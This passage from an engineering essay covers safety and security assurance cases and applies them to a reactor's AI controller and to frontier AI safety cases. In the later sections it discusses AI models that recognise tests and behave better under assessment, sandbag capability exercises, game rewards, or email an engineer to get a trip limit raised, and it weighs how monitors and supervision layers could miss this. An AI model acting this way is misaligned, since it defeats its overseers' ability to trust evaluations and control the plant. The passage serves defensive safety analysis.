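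| The company can handle future malicious events | True only if its response is quick enough |
| Only an expert could attack the trip | Probably false, because the method is now public |

The claim about vulnerabilities will become outdated at a time nobody can predict. It would be more honest to write "the company has dealt with the vulnerabilities known in March" and to add a claim about how fast it will deal with new ones. BSI (2025) recommends that companies use its guide to mistaken assumptions to review an earlier assurance case when they change a system. By this reasoning, a newly published flaw is a good reason to review the case even when the plant has not changed.

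Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that safety justification may be too slow for security. If a company needs three months to review the case and relevant flaws appear every two months, the case is never current. Separating the claims that expire from those that do not could help, because the company would review only part of the case each time.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Roughly, a company must take a further measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that showing that security risks are ALARP will be "problematical", but do not explain why in detail.

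The calculation from the reactor makes it clear. Suppose a burst would cost £100 million and the plant will run for another 20 years. A spare cooling pump that halves the accidental burst frequency of one in a million years is worth

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 20 × £100 million = £1,000.

The company can defend this figure with pump records, and it can reasonably decline to buy a £50,000 pump. A separate laptop for the trip would reduce the probability of a burst during an attack from 0.01 to 0.0001. If attacks happen *f* times a year, the laptop is worth

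*f* × 0.0099 × 20 × £100 million = *f* × £19.8 million.

The laptop is worth £19,800 if there is one attack in a thousand years, but only £198 if there is one in 100,000 years. If it costs £10,000 to buy and maintain, it is well worth buying at the first rate and about fifty times too expensive at the second. No one can tell from records of past attacks which rate is right.

Johnson and Kelly describe the same difficulty as one of proportionality. They note that engineers should match their effort to the size of the risk, but that harm is less clearly defined in security than in safety and it is much harder to tell whether engineers have met a security goal.

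IET (2017), a briefing from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, nevertheless applied this kind of test to attacks. It defined a safety-related secure system as one that can maintain safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" when subject to hostile acts. Because the definition assumes that an attack is under way, it leaves out *f*, and without *f* the words "reasonably practicable" lose much of their usual meaning.

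A company can also argue that it has followed recognised good practice. This is probably the best argument available, and it should be enough for a £10,000 laptop. It is less convincing for unusual or expensive measures, because engineers have few established examples of good practice in combining safety and security.

### Codes of practice in the United Kingdom

The retrofit approach became the basis of official guidance. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) publishes three layers of documents on security-informed safety. One explains the overall approach, another applies it to real but anonymised systems, and the last explains how to build assurance cases from claims, arguments and evidence. An assurance case is the general form of a safety case and can also cover security or reliability.

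The government also sponsored codes of practice for road vehicles and railways. The vehicle code is PAS 11281, the BSI document discussed earlier with ISO 26262 for its advice on attack combinations and fleets. NPSA publishes the rail code, which has appendices on network security, secure coding and interactions between safety and security. The codes are mainly for people with a safety background who need to know how attacks affect their existing work.

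Robert Stroud, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, has compared the vehicle code with ISO/SAE 21434 in slides about BSI's revision of the code. ISO/SAE 21434 provides a general framework for managing risk, while the code advises on particular controls. The code concentrates on safety but covers roadside systems and other parts of the transport network as well as vehicles. A proposed interpretation of UN Regulation 155 would let manufacturers use the code, and other standards on claims, arguments and evidence, to justify their design decisions. This would give carmakers a practical reason to write such arguments without obliging them to.

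### Two linked cases instead of one

Johnson and Kelly doubt that companies will adopt a fully unified method. They say that many such methods ignore organisational difficulties to make unification look possible, and that none had become widespread. Safety teams are often large and established, while security teams are small and short of qualified people. If a joint analysis needs everyone in one room for several days, the security engineers may not be available.

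The Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), in which separate teams exchange information at agreed points, adapts existing software safety principles to security. Under these principles, engineers should define security requirements that address the software's contribution to vulnerabilities, preserve the intent of those requirements as they divide them into smaller ones, and satisfy them. They should also find and mitigate any vulnerabilities that the software itself introduces. Their confidence that they have done all this should match how much the software contributes to the risk. The safety and security cases then have a similar structure, which makes it easier to see where a claim in one depends on a claim in the other.

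Engineers record the links between the two cases in a model. At the reactor, the security case might contain an entry for the trip's programming port, with a link to the hazard "the trip does not act at 110 °C" in the safety case. When somebody publishes the flaw in June, the security team changes its entry, and the link alerts the safety team to review the hazard. The safety engineers can decide whether to keep the reactor running without understanding the flaw, as long as they know that somebody may be able to change the trip's program.

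This seems better suited to frequent changes than a single large case. Its main weakness is that someone has to think to create each link. If nobody linked the maintenance laptop to the trip, the safety team would get no alert about a flaw in the laptop.

The 2019 paper presents the framework as a candidate solution and lists expected benefits, but reports no results from a project. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) then implements it with a Bayesian network for IEC 61508 and Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

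The Safety-Critical Systems Club adopted the framework in its 2025 guidance on co-assurance, which builds on a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The code contains shared principles for the two fields and extra "what if" questions about attacks to ask in a safety analysis. The club's working group wrote its own guidance on how to structure a combined argument because it saw little available.

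According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, when the guidance appeared the group was still working on how to evaluate risk where safety and security meet, including risks that emerge in operation and trade-offs between the two. It had put a project on common terminology on hold. The guidance therefore covers how teams should coordinate their work, which engineers can settle by agreement. The unfinished work on risk includes the problem that makes ALARP so difficult to apply to security.

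### Use by regulators and industry

*Using an Assurance Case Framework to Develop Security Strategy and Policies* (Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues, 2017) is a detailed case study of a regulator instead of a device. Bloomfield and colleagues helped an anonymised safety regulator decide how to respond to cyber-attacks. They turned its stated vision of a safe and secure sector into a claim that there is justified confidence that attacks do not pose unacceptable risks. They then divided the claim between the regulator and other interested parties, and between the present and the future, until they had seven objectives for a programme of work.

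Some of these objectives concern the regulator's staff and procedures, and others concern the standards it relies on or the industry's ability to cope with new threats. The analysis also found that an attacker might target the regulator's ordinary office computers to damage public confidence in the regulator, even though such an attack would not endanger anyone directly. The last objective therefore includes managing real and perceived sources of doubt and answering claims that a system is vulnerable.

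The study shows that people can use the method to organise a complicated discussion, but not that the resulting policy made the industry safer. The claims were future goals, so there was little evidence for them yet. The people who reported the result had also developed the method.

Demand for security assurance is growing. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2025) attributes the importance of security assurance to the increasing connectivity of safety-critical systems. ISO (2025) published guidance for hospitals and manufacturers on assurance cases for the safety and security of health care software.

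Practical examples have been slower to appear, and twelve years after the device case, a company would still have had trouble finding a tested one to copy. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), a British government publication, reports that there had been no exemplars for integrating safety and human-factors data with Secure by Design, the government's approach of building security into projects from the start. The advisory describes work to build and evaluate one.

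### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

The most serious general objection to safety cases is that their authors set out to prove a system is safe and tend to find what they are looking for. After investigating the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. Leveson has argued that certification should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

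SCSC's 2021 guidance accepts much of Leveson's argument. It describes how authors collect favourable evidence, examine unfavourable evidence more strictly, and resist new findings that contradict years of work. It does not go as far as Leveson, because an analysis that looked only for danger would also be biased. Instead, it proposes a case that covers both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. A case that fails to support its top claim can also be a success, since the company learns from it that the plant is not ready.

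Engineers can record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a safety case's argument. Suppose the case claims that the reactor's trip will act at 110 °C. A report that the same model failed to act at another plant would cast doubt on the claim itself. The possibility that a technician copied last year's test results without doing the test would cast doubt on the evidence. If somebody could change the program after a genuine test, the results would still be sound but might no longer support the claim. The engineers write down each doubt, look for evidence that would settle it, and leave the doubt visible if they find none.

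Defeaters suit security well because engineers can use them to record, within the argument, how an attack could make a claim false. They also help with claims that may not stay true. When a new flaw is published, engineers can add it as a defeater, and readers can see which claims it affects.

It is less certain that defeaters cure confirmation bias. If the people who wrote the case also write the defeaters, they may choose doubts they can easily answer, or accept weaker evidence than they would demand from a critic. The SCSC guidance advises organisations to ask "Why am I wrong?" and to encourage disagreement, but it includes no measurements of whether this works and says that reliable ways to reduce bias are scarce. A separate team with time and access to the equipment would probably raise more useful doubts than the case's writers would. At the reactor, this could mean paying penetration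 testers to try to disprove the claim about the trip.

The guidance also covers only unintentional bias, and treats deliberately omitting unwelcome evidence as a different matter. Recording doubts helps with deliberate omission only if somebody can settle them independently. For example, the developers of the trip might record that their analysis tool could be withholding findings, but they could not remove that doubt by running the same tool again.

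## Applying the methods to an AI system that may act strategically

Unlike an analysis tool that withholds findings because somebody has tampered with it, a strategic component could mislead its assessors without any tampering. Suppose the company replaces the reactor's control computer with an AI controller that sets the cooling valve and the feed rate. The controller is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Its developers trained it in a simulator to maximise production while holding the reactor's contents near 80 °C. The alarm, the trip and the relief valve are unchanged. The company does not know whether the controller will behave in service as it does in tests.

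### How the standards classify AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, sorts AI technology into three classes. Its text is identical to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Class | Can engineers show that it reduces risk enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but additional methods can fill the gap |
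| III | No known set of methods is sufficient |

One product can contain components of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

The report also classifies AI by how it is used. Level A is for AI inside a safety function, level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing such a function, and level C is for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly. Level D is for AI separated well enough from the safety function to have no effect on it. Level C includes AI techniques that change how often a safety system has to act. The reactor's controller does this, because the trip has to act whenever the controller lets the contents overheat. At this level, the classification allows learning only during development, so it would not cover a controller that kept learning in service.

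The third edition of IEC 61508 will use similar classes. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies on its own to class I software. For class II software, it applies together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. It does not list class III software as covered, but a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore sell SIL 3 hardware for a class III controller, although the SIL would not cover the controller's decisions.

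Experts on AI and on functional safety are still writing the TS 22440 series together. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to the German project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The part with examples was open for comment as a committee draft until 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI says that this part includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

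Carmakers have a separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It covers dangerous behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. According to ISO's contents list, it has clauses on assurance arguments, on the safety analysis of AI systems, and on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument while cars are in use. A series of full standards is planned. ISO registered the vocabulary part on 7 October 2026, and its scope covers only undesired vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors".

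### Whether the standards consider a component that misleads its assessors

None of these scopes mentions a component that behaves differently when it is being assessed. The risk factors in TR 5469 are the degree of automation, transparency, the complexity of the environment, malicious inputs, hardware and the maturity of the technology. Malicious inputs, such as stickers that make a camera system misread an object, come from outside the system.

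The closest match is reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In the report's example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people learns to follow the same people around and may miss critical events elsewhere. Developers can counter this with an independent system that checks whether the rewards were deserved. The camera system can exploit a badly chosen score without a model of its assessors, whereas a controller that ran the reactor hot only when no inspector was present would need such a model, or at least a signal that correlated with inspections.

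Engineers could also classify such behaviour as a systematic failure triggered by the absence of a test. This fits the definition well, but testing is least likely to find a fault that appears only outside tests. The wrong trip limit in the earlier example appeared whenever both feed valves were open, whether or not the system was being tested.

A third possibility is the rule in IEC 61508 on malevolent and unauthorised actions. In the 2025 draft, this rule does not specify who or what must carry out the action. But the next item in the draft's scope refers to "unauthorized persons", and the committee probably did not have the plant's own controller in mind.

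### Evidence that models recognise tests

Software can behave better in tests without having aims of its own. Volkswagen reportedly sold diesel cars with engine software that detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully cleaned the exhaust only during those tests. People at the company intended the deception, but the test results were as misleading as if the software had intended it.

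Large language models seem able to learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone programming them to. In one experiment reported in 2025, researchers mixed records of published tests with records of ordinary use and asked models which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In another experiment reported that year, developers trained models not to break rules covertly. The models covertly broke rules far less often afterwards, but they also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they behaved better when they wrote this.

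A model that can sort records on request might never use that ability unprompted. The training experiment is more worrying for a safety engineer because behaviour changed along with recognition. It does not establish an intention to mislead, because the tests may have resembled the examples on which developers trained the models to behave well. Similarly, an operator who follows the manual more closely during an inspection may be trying to mislead the inspector, or the inspection may just have reminded them of the manual.

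Under either explanation, tests that the model recognises make its ordinary behaviour look better than it is. The remedy, however, depends on which explanation is correct. More varied training should help a model that has learned good behaviour too narrowly, but it might teach a model that conceals its behaviour to conceal it better. Both experiments involved language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a controller that reads temperatures and moves valves.

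### How many tests the company would need

Suppose the company wants evidence that the AI controller mishandles fewer than one disturbance in 1,000. If the true probability were exactly 10⁻³, the controller would pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 99% confidence, this has to fall to 1%, so the company needs

*n* = ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600

trials without a failure. This follows the advice in TR 5469 to derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the desired confidence. A simulator might run the trials overnight. On the real reactor, at one a day, they would take more than twelve years.

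The calculation requires the trials to be representative of service. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a strategic controller recognises 99% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the rest. It then fails a given test with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The probability that it passes 1,000 independent tests is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An honest controller that never fails would be certain to pass all 1,000 tests, while a strategic one would pass them all with probability 0.37, so the clean record favours the honest hypothesis by only 2.7 to 1. If the engineers initially thought there was a 10% chance that the controller was strategic, the clean record would reduce that to about 4%.

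The result depends heavily on how many tests the controller recognises.

| Tests recognised | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Odds in favour of honesty | Clean tests needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.004% | 23,000 to 1 | 460 |
| 99% | 37% | 2.7 to 1 | 4,600 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 46,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |

A company can run more tests fairly cheaply, but it has no good way to find out which row applies to its controller. The strategic controller in the 99% row also roughly meets the original target in testing, since it fails one test in 1,000. In service, where there are no tests to recognise, it would misbehave one time in ten, a hundred times the failure rate measured in testing.

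Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the controller recognises each test independently. A single feature of the simulator, such as sensor noise that is too regular, could let the controller recognise every test. If there is a 99% chance of this, the controller passes all 1,000 tests with a probability of about 99%, and the clean record is almost worthless as evidence. This resembles the common-cause problem with the two trip channels.

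Making the tests more realistic should therefore help more than adding tests of the same kind. For simulators used with perception systems, one sign of realism that TR 5469 mentions is that human observers cannot tell the simulation from reality, but a neural network might detect differences that people miss. The company could instead replay recorded data from the working reactor, but those records contain few emergencies, which the tests most need to cover. It should also look for ordinary clues that could reveal a test. For example, an acceptance test at the reactor might always begin at exactly 80.0 °C, on a Monday, with the maintenance laptop connected.

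Operating experience avoids part of the problem because the controller is doing its real job. Safety standards already accept operating history as "proven in use" evidence for some equipment, and the IEC is rewriting its annex on this for the third edition of IEC 61508. A good history would be evidence that a controller does not misbehave in 10% of ordinary situations. It would be much weaker evidence that the controller is not waiting for a rare opportunity, such as the four hours in which a technician has bypassed the trip.

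A failed test is still informative in all these cases. If the controller overheats the simulated vessel even once, the company has found something to correct, whatever the reason.

### The controller as a faulty component

The safety engineers could treat the controller as one more thing that breaks. They enter it in the layer of protection analysis as a cause of overheating, estimate how often this happens, and rely on the other layers. If the controller causes overheating 0.1 times a year, like the lost cooling in the earlier example, the vessel bursts about once in a million years. If tests were too optimistic and the true figure is ten times a year, the result is

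10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ bursts a year,

a hundred times the tolerated frequency. In practice, an ordinary fault of this kind would show itself early. After a few alarms the company would replace the controller. A strategic controller might cause no alarms for years, so the count of past alarms would say little about the next one.

TR 5469 contains several designs that would reduce the company's dependence on the controller. A monitor can watch for unsafe behaviour and switch to a conventional backup controller, or a supervision function without AI can restrict the controller's commands to a safe range. Fixed limits on the commands are often unsuitable for systems that respond slowly. Suppose the reactor heats up by 6 °C a minute and extra cooling takes two minutes to stop the rise. The temperature then climbs another 12 °C after the cooling valve opens, so the backup has to take over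 by 98 °C to stay below the trip limit. At twice that heating rate, it would have to take over by 86 °C. The limit therefore has to depend on the rate of heating as well as the temperature.

If the supervision function confines an AI controller to a very narrow range, the controller can do little more than the limiter would do alone. A company that buys the controller to get 5% more output may then lose that gain.

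Some of these measures work better than others against a strategic controller. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs would miss misbehavior that occurs on ordinary readings. A monitor that checks the valve positions and temperatures would catch more, as long as it has its own sensors. Having two copies of the same network vote would add almost nothing, because they would fail together, as two trips with the same programming error do. The report also recommends that engineers consider how independent an AI monitor is from the system it watches.

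### The controller as an insider

Under IEC 62443, the security team could treat the AI controller as an insider, like an operator who disconnects an alarm at night, and ask what an employee with the same access could do.

The controller already has a valid identity on the network, so a stronger login would not keep it out, and its permissions matter more. It needs to read the temperature and move two valves, but it does not need to silence the alarm, change the trip limit or write files to the maintenance laptop, which also connects to the trip.

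If the controller might behave differently in tests, the company should also treat inspection dates and test scenarios as confidential and keep them out of any data the controller can read. This can make a maintenance calendar sensitive, which an assessor would not normally expect.

The comparison with an employee also misleads in places. Least privilege cannot remove the controller's most dangerous permission, because the controller has to move the cooling valve to do its job. Employers rely on references, supervision and the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which have no clear equivalent for software. Braband's method relies on similar assumptions when it allows reductions for attackers who have to be on site or whom investigators could trace. The controller is always on site, and there is no reason to think that tracing would deter it, so analysts should not give it either reduction.

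It is also unclear what motivation to assume when choosing a security level. A human insider may have a grudge or a debt, but the controller's training rewarded output, and nobody knows how far that carries over into what it does in service. The security team could avoid guessing by assuming the highest grade of motivation. This would lead to SL 4 for the connections around the controller, which is expensive. The rule that certain actions need a second person's approval would still help, provided that another copy of the controller cannot give the approval.

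### The controller in STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec seems the most natural fit, since it already treats computers as controllers and is based on the premise that intent matters little for preventing losses. The analysts would add the AI controller to the control structure and look for unsafe commands it could issue.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
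| Increase cooling | The temperature is rising towards 95 °C | – | After the reaction has started to run away | Before the temperature has stopped rising |
| Increase feed | – | Cooling is already at its maximum | Before extra cooling has taken effect | Until the reaction gives off more heat than the cooling can remove |

These entries apply whether or not the controller has made a mistake, but the causal scenarios differ. In the lander and the ferry, the computer acted on a false picture of its surroundings. A strategic controller could have an accurate picture and still choose the unsafe command, because its training gave production more weight than the engineers intended. Better sensors would not help, so the analysts have to examine how the developers trained the controller and what they rewarded.

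The method reveals more if the analysts also draw the assessment itself as a control loop. The assessor is then the controller, with commands such as "approve" and "withdraw". The AI controller is the controlled process, and the test results are the feedback. One unsafe command is to approve an AI controller that will overheat the vessel in service. The assessor might do this because the simulator leaves out a type of disturbance, because someone copied last year's results, or because the AI controller recognised the tests. All three make the feedback misleading, but in the last case the distortion comes from the component that the assessor is trying to judge.

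Once the analysts have seen this, they can ask for feedback from another source. A temperature sensor that the controller cannot read or influence would record how the vessel is run between inspections. An engineer could compare these records with the test results, which would show the company any difference between them, though not the reason for it.

Because STPA-Sec does not rank its results, the company cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on this scenario than on a worn pump. The method also depends on the analysts including the assessor in the diagram, which a team concerned only with the running plant might not do.

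### Limits that do not depend on motive

In all three treatments, a protection that works without the controller's cooperation is worth more than a prediction of what the controller will do. Suppose full cooling removes 500 kW of heat. The company fits a mechanical stop that keeps the cooling valve at least 60% open, which in this plant ensures at least 300 kW of cooling. It also puts a plate in the feed pipe to restrict the flow of liquids, so that they release at most 280 kW. The cooling will then keep up as long as the water flows, even if the controller chooses the worst permitted settings, whether through error or for any other reason.

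The protection reduces production, because the plant could otherwise run at more than 280 kW. It also works only if the calculation's assumptions about the chemistry hold. If the controller first cools the vessel to 40 °C, the liquids may collect without reacting much. When the contents warm up again, the accumulated material could react all at once and release far more than 280 kW. A controller trained in a simulator could find this sequence simply because it briefly raises output. The engineers therefore need a relief valve large enough for the accumulated charge, or a separate device that shuts the feed when the vessel is too cold.

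The company can sort the claims in its safety case by how they would fare if the controller behaved differently in service.

| Claim | Position if the tests misled the assessors |
|---|---|
| The relief valve opens at its set pressure | Unaffected |
| The trip shuts the feed at 110 °C | Unaffected if the controller cannot reach the trip or its laptop |
| The operator has several minutes after the alarm | Holds only if the controller cannot silence the alarm or heat the vessel faster |
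| The trip has to act less than once in ten years | No longer supported |
| The controller keeps the contents near 80 °C | No longer supported |

The company bought the simulator to make the last two claims, and it can still use them to plan production and maintenance. For safety, the company would be wiser to choose the other protections as if the controller might try to overheat the vessel once, at the worst moment. As with the outside intruder, that moment would come while the trip is bypassed, so the company should shut off the feed by hand whenever it bypasses the trip.

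### Safety cases for frontier AI

A general-purpose AI model has no physical safeguard like a relief valve, so developers have to support the claim that it is safe in other ways. The most advanced of these models are usually called *frontier AI*. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber-attacks, because the model cannot help attackers much.

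The template starts from risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the attacker is a technically minded person without security training who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer looks for the easiest such scenarios, reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice system. If the AI model does not let the novice perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade up, the result supports the claim.

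The developer shows that the model does badly at the exercises and infers that it would also do badly at real attacks. This inference holds only if the exercises are representative and, for a strategic model, only if the model tried to do well. Unlike a reactor controller, which has a reason to do well when it recognises a test, a model that recognises one of these exercises would have a reason to do badly.

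This kind of concealment may be somewhat harder. Suppose a capable model recognises 99% of 1,000 exercises and deliberately fails them but solves the rest. It would solve about ten, perhaps including some that no apprentice could manage. The total score would still look reassuringly low, so the developer should check which exercises the model solved as well as how many. A model that solves a few very hard exercises and fails many easy ones deserves more investigation.

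Goemans and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from two other kinds, both of which accept that the system could cause harm. A control argument relies on safeguards to prevent the harm, while a trustworthiness argument relies on the system to behave well anyway. At the reactor, the mechanical stop and the feed plate support a control argument, and the simulator tests support a trustworthiness argument. The template uses an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood of the three. But inability arguments become unavailable as models improve, which would leave developers with the two that are harder to make.

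The template covers new kinds of attack separately. Developers may not be able to foresee these attacks, so they must provide evidence that they monitor for them after release, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can respond effectively. This resembles the claim about future malicious events in the 2013 device case. This approach works less well for a model that anyone can download and copy, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

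In 2024, Goemans and colleagues did not think a full safety case, covering all risks over a frontier model's lifetime, was feasible. Their template uses a qualitative threshold, "no unacceptable risk", because they did not think anyone could reliably evaluate a numerical one. They suggest that STPA or FMEA could support the claim that the developer has identified all the major kinds of risk. Either would make the search more systematic, but no method can prove that the list is complete, as Leveson accepts for hazards.

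### Confidence in a long argument

A reader of such a case still has to decide how far to believe it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a number on this for a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts. They needed 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the whole. The reason is simple if all seven have to be true and are independent:

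0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

Multiplying 95% confidence across seven parts gives only about 70% confidence in the whole. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each part. Adding up the doubts instead gives almost the same requirement, since 7 × 0.7% is 4.9%. A full safety case would have many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach where the parts involve predictions.

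Confidence in a claim is not the same as the probability of failure. They compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and turns out to be right 19 times in 20. The two do affect each other, however. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and that if this is wrong, the system fails one time in ten. The overall failure probability could then be

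0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006.

More than four-fifths of this comes from the 5% doubt, so reducing the claimed failure rate further would make little difference until the developer had dealt with the doubt.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But if both rely on the model's behaviour in tests, both could be wrong because the model recognised the tests. If that possibility accounts for half of each argument's 10%, confidence cannot exceed 95%, however many similar arguments the developer adds. A second argument based on a physical limit or restricted access would be better than another set of tests.

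Barrett and colleagues also propose making the probability estimates reproducible by using language models as the experts in the Delphi method, where experts estimate a quantity and revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Others can then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate, though, and models with similar training might share a blind spot, perhaps about the behaviour of models like themselves. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outside reviewers with the explicit task of finding flaws, which seems more dependable.

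Standards for cars and aircraft specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires. As of 2025 no such standard existed for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves when they had done enough. A company that profits from releasing a model is in a poor position to make this decision alone.

### Whether the hazards can be bounded

Supporters of extending the existing methods can point out that safety engineers have always had to use components they could not fully trust. Operators fall asleep, and programs contain errors that testing missed. Engineers respond by limiting what a component can do and adding protections that do not depend on it. TR 5469 expressly covers non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The reactor's relief valve responds to pressure, so it would work the same way with a much more intelligent controller.

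The methods have some benefit even when they fall short of a guarantee. Goemans and colleagues expect even imperfect safety cases to make developers reason more carefully and to show where people disagree. Barrett and colleagues similarly found their own numbers hard to defend but useful for improving the case. At a minimum, developers have to write down assumptions, such as "the model did not recognise these tests", that they could otherwise leave unstated.

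The opposing argument is that all these methods need a boundary, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context of deployment. For the reactor, the context is one vessel, two liquids and a few valves. The developer of a model that millions of people use cannot list its contexts, so it cannot go through them one at a time as a HAZOP team goes through pipes. TR 5469 describes a milder form of this difficulty, in which a vague specification makes it hard to define a tolerable level of safety because the definition of a safety function depends on the specification.

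Text output also has no equivalent of the mechanical stop. An engineer can calculate the most heat that a feed pipe can deliver, but not the most harm that a page of text can cause, because the page could be a poem or a working attack on the trip. A filter strict enough to exclude every dangerous page would probably exclude many useful ones, just as an overly strict limiter leaves the controller nothing to do.

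The boundary can move quickly, as the reactor example shows. Suppose the company gives its AI controller access to email so that it can also write maintenance reports. The controller still cannot change the trip limit directly, but it can now tell the maintenance engineer that the trip has been giving false alarms and that the supplier recommends 130 °C. If the engineer believes this and changes the limit, the controller has caused the change through a person authorized to make it. The mechanical stop and the relief valve would still work. The STPA diagram would need new arrows from the controller to the engineer and to every other person it can email.

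The number of such connections seems to matter more than how intelligent the system is. The hazard analysis for a very capable model that can only move two valves within mechanical limits is of ordinary size, while the analysis for a less capable model with email, web access and a company credit card may be impossible to finish. This is a reason to extend the methods to particular installations, where a company can decide which connections to allow, rather than attempt a single safety case for all uses of a general-purpose model. A developer could still make narrower claims, for example that the model gives a novice little help with known kinds of attack, and leave each plant to show that its own installation is safe. The plant would then depend on the developer for information about the model's training and tests, much as it depends on the trip's manufacturer to deal with flaws it cannot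 find or correct itself.
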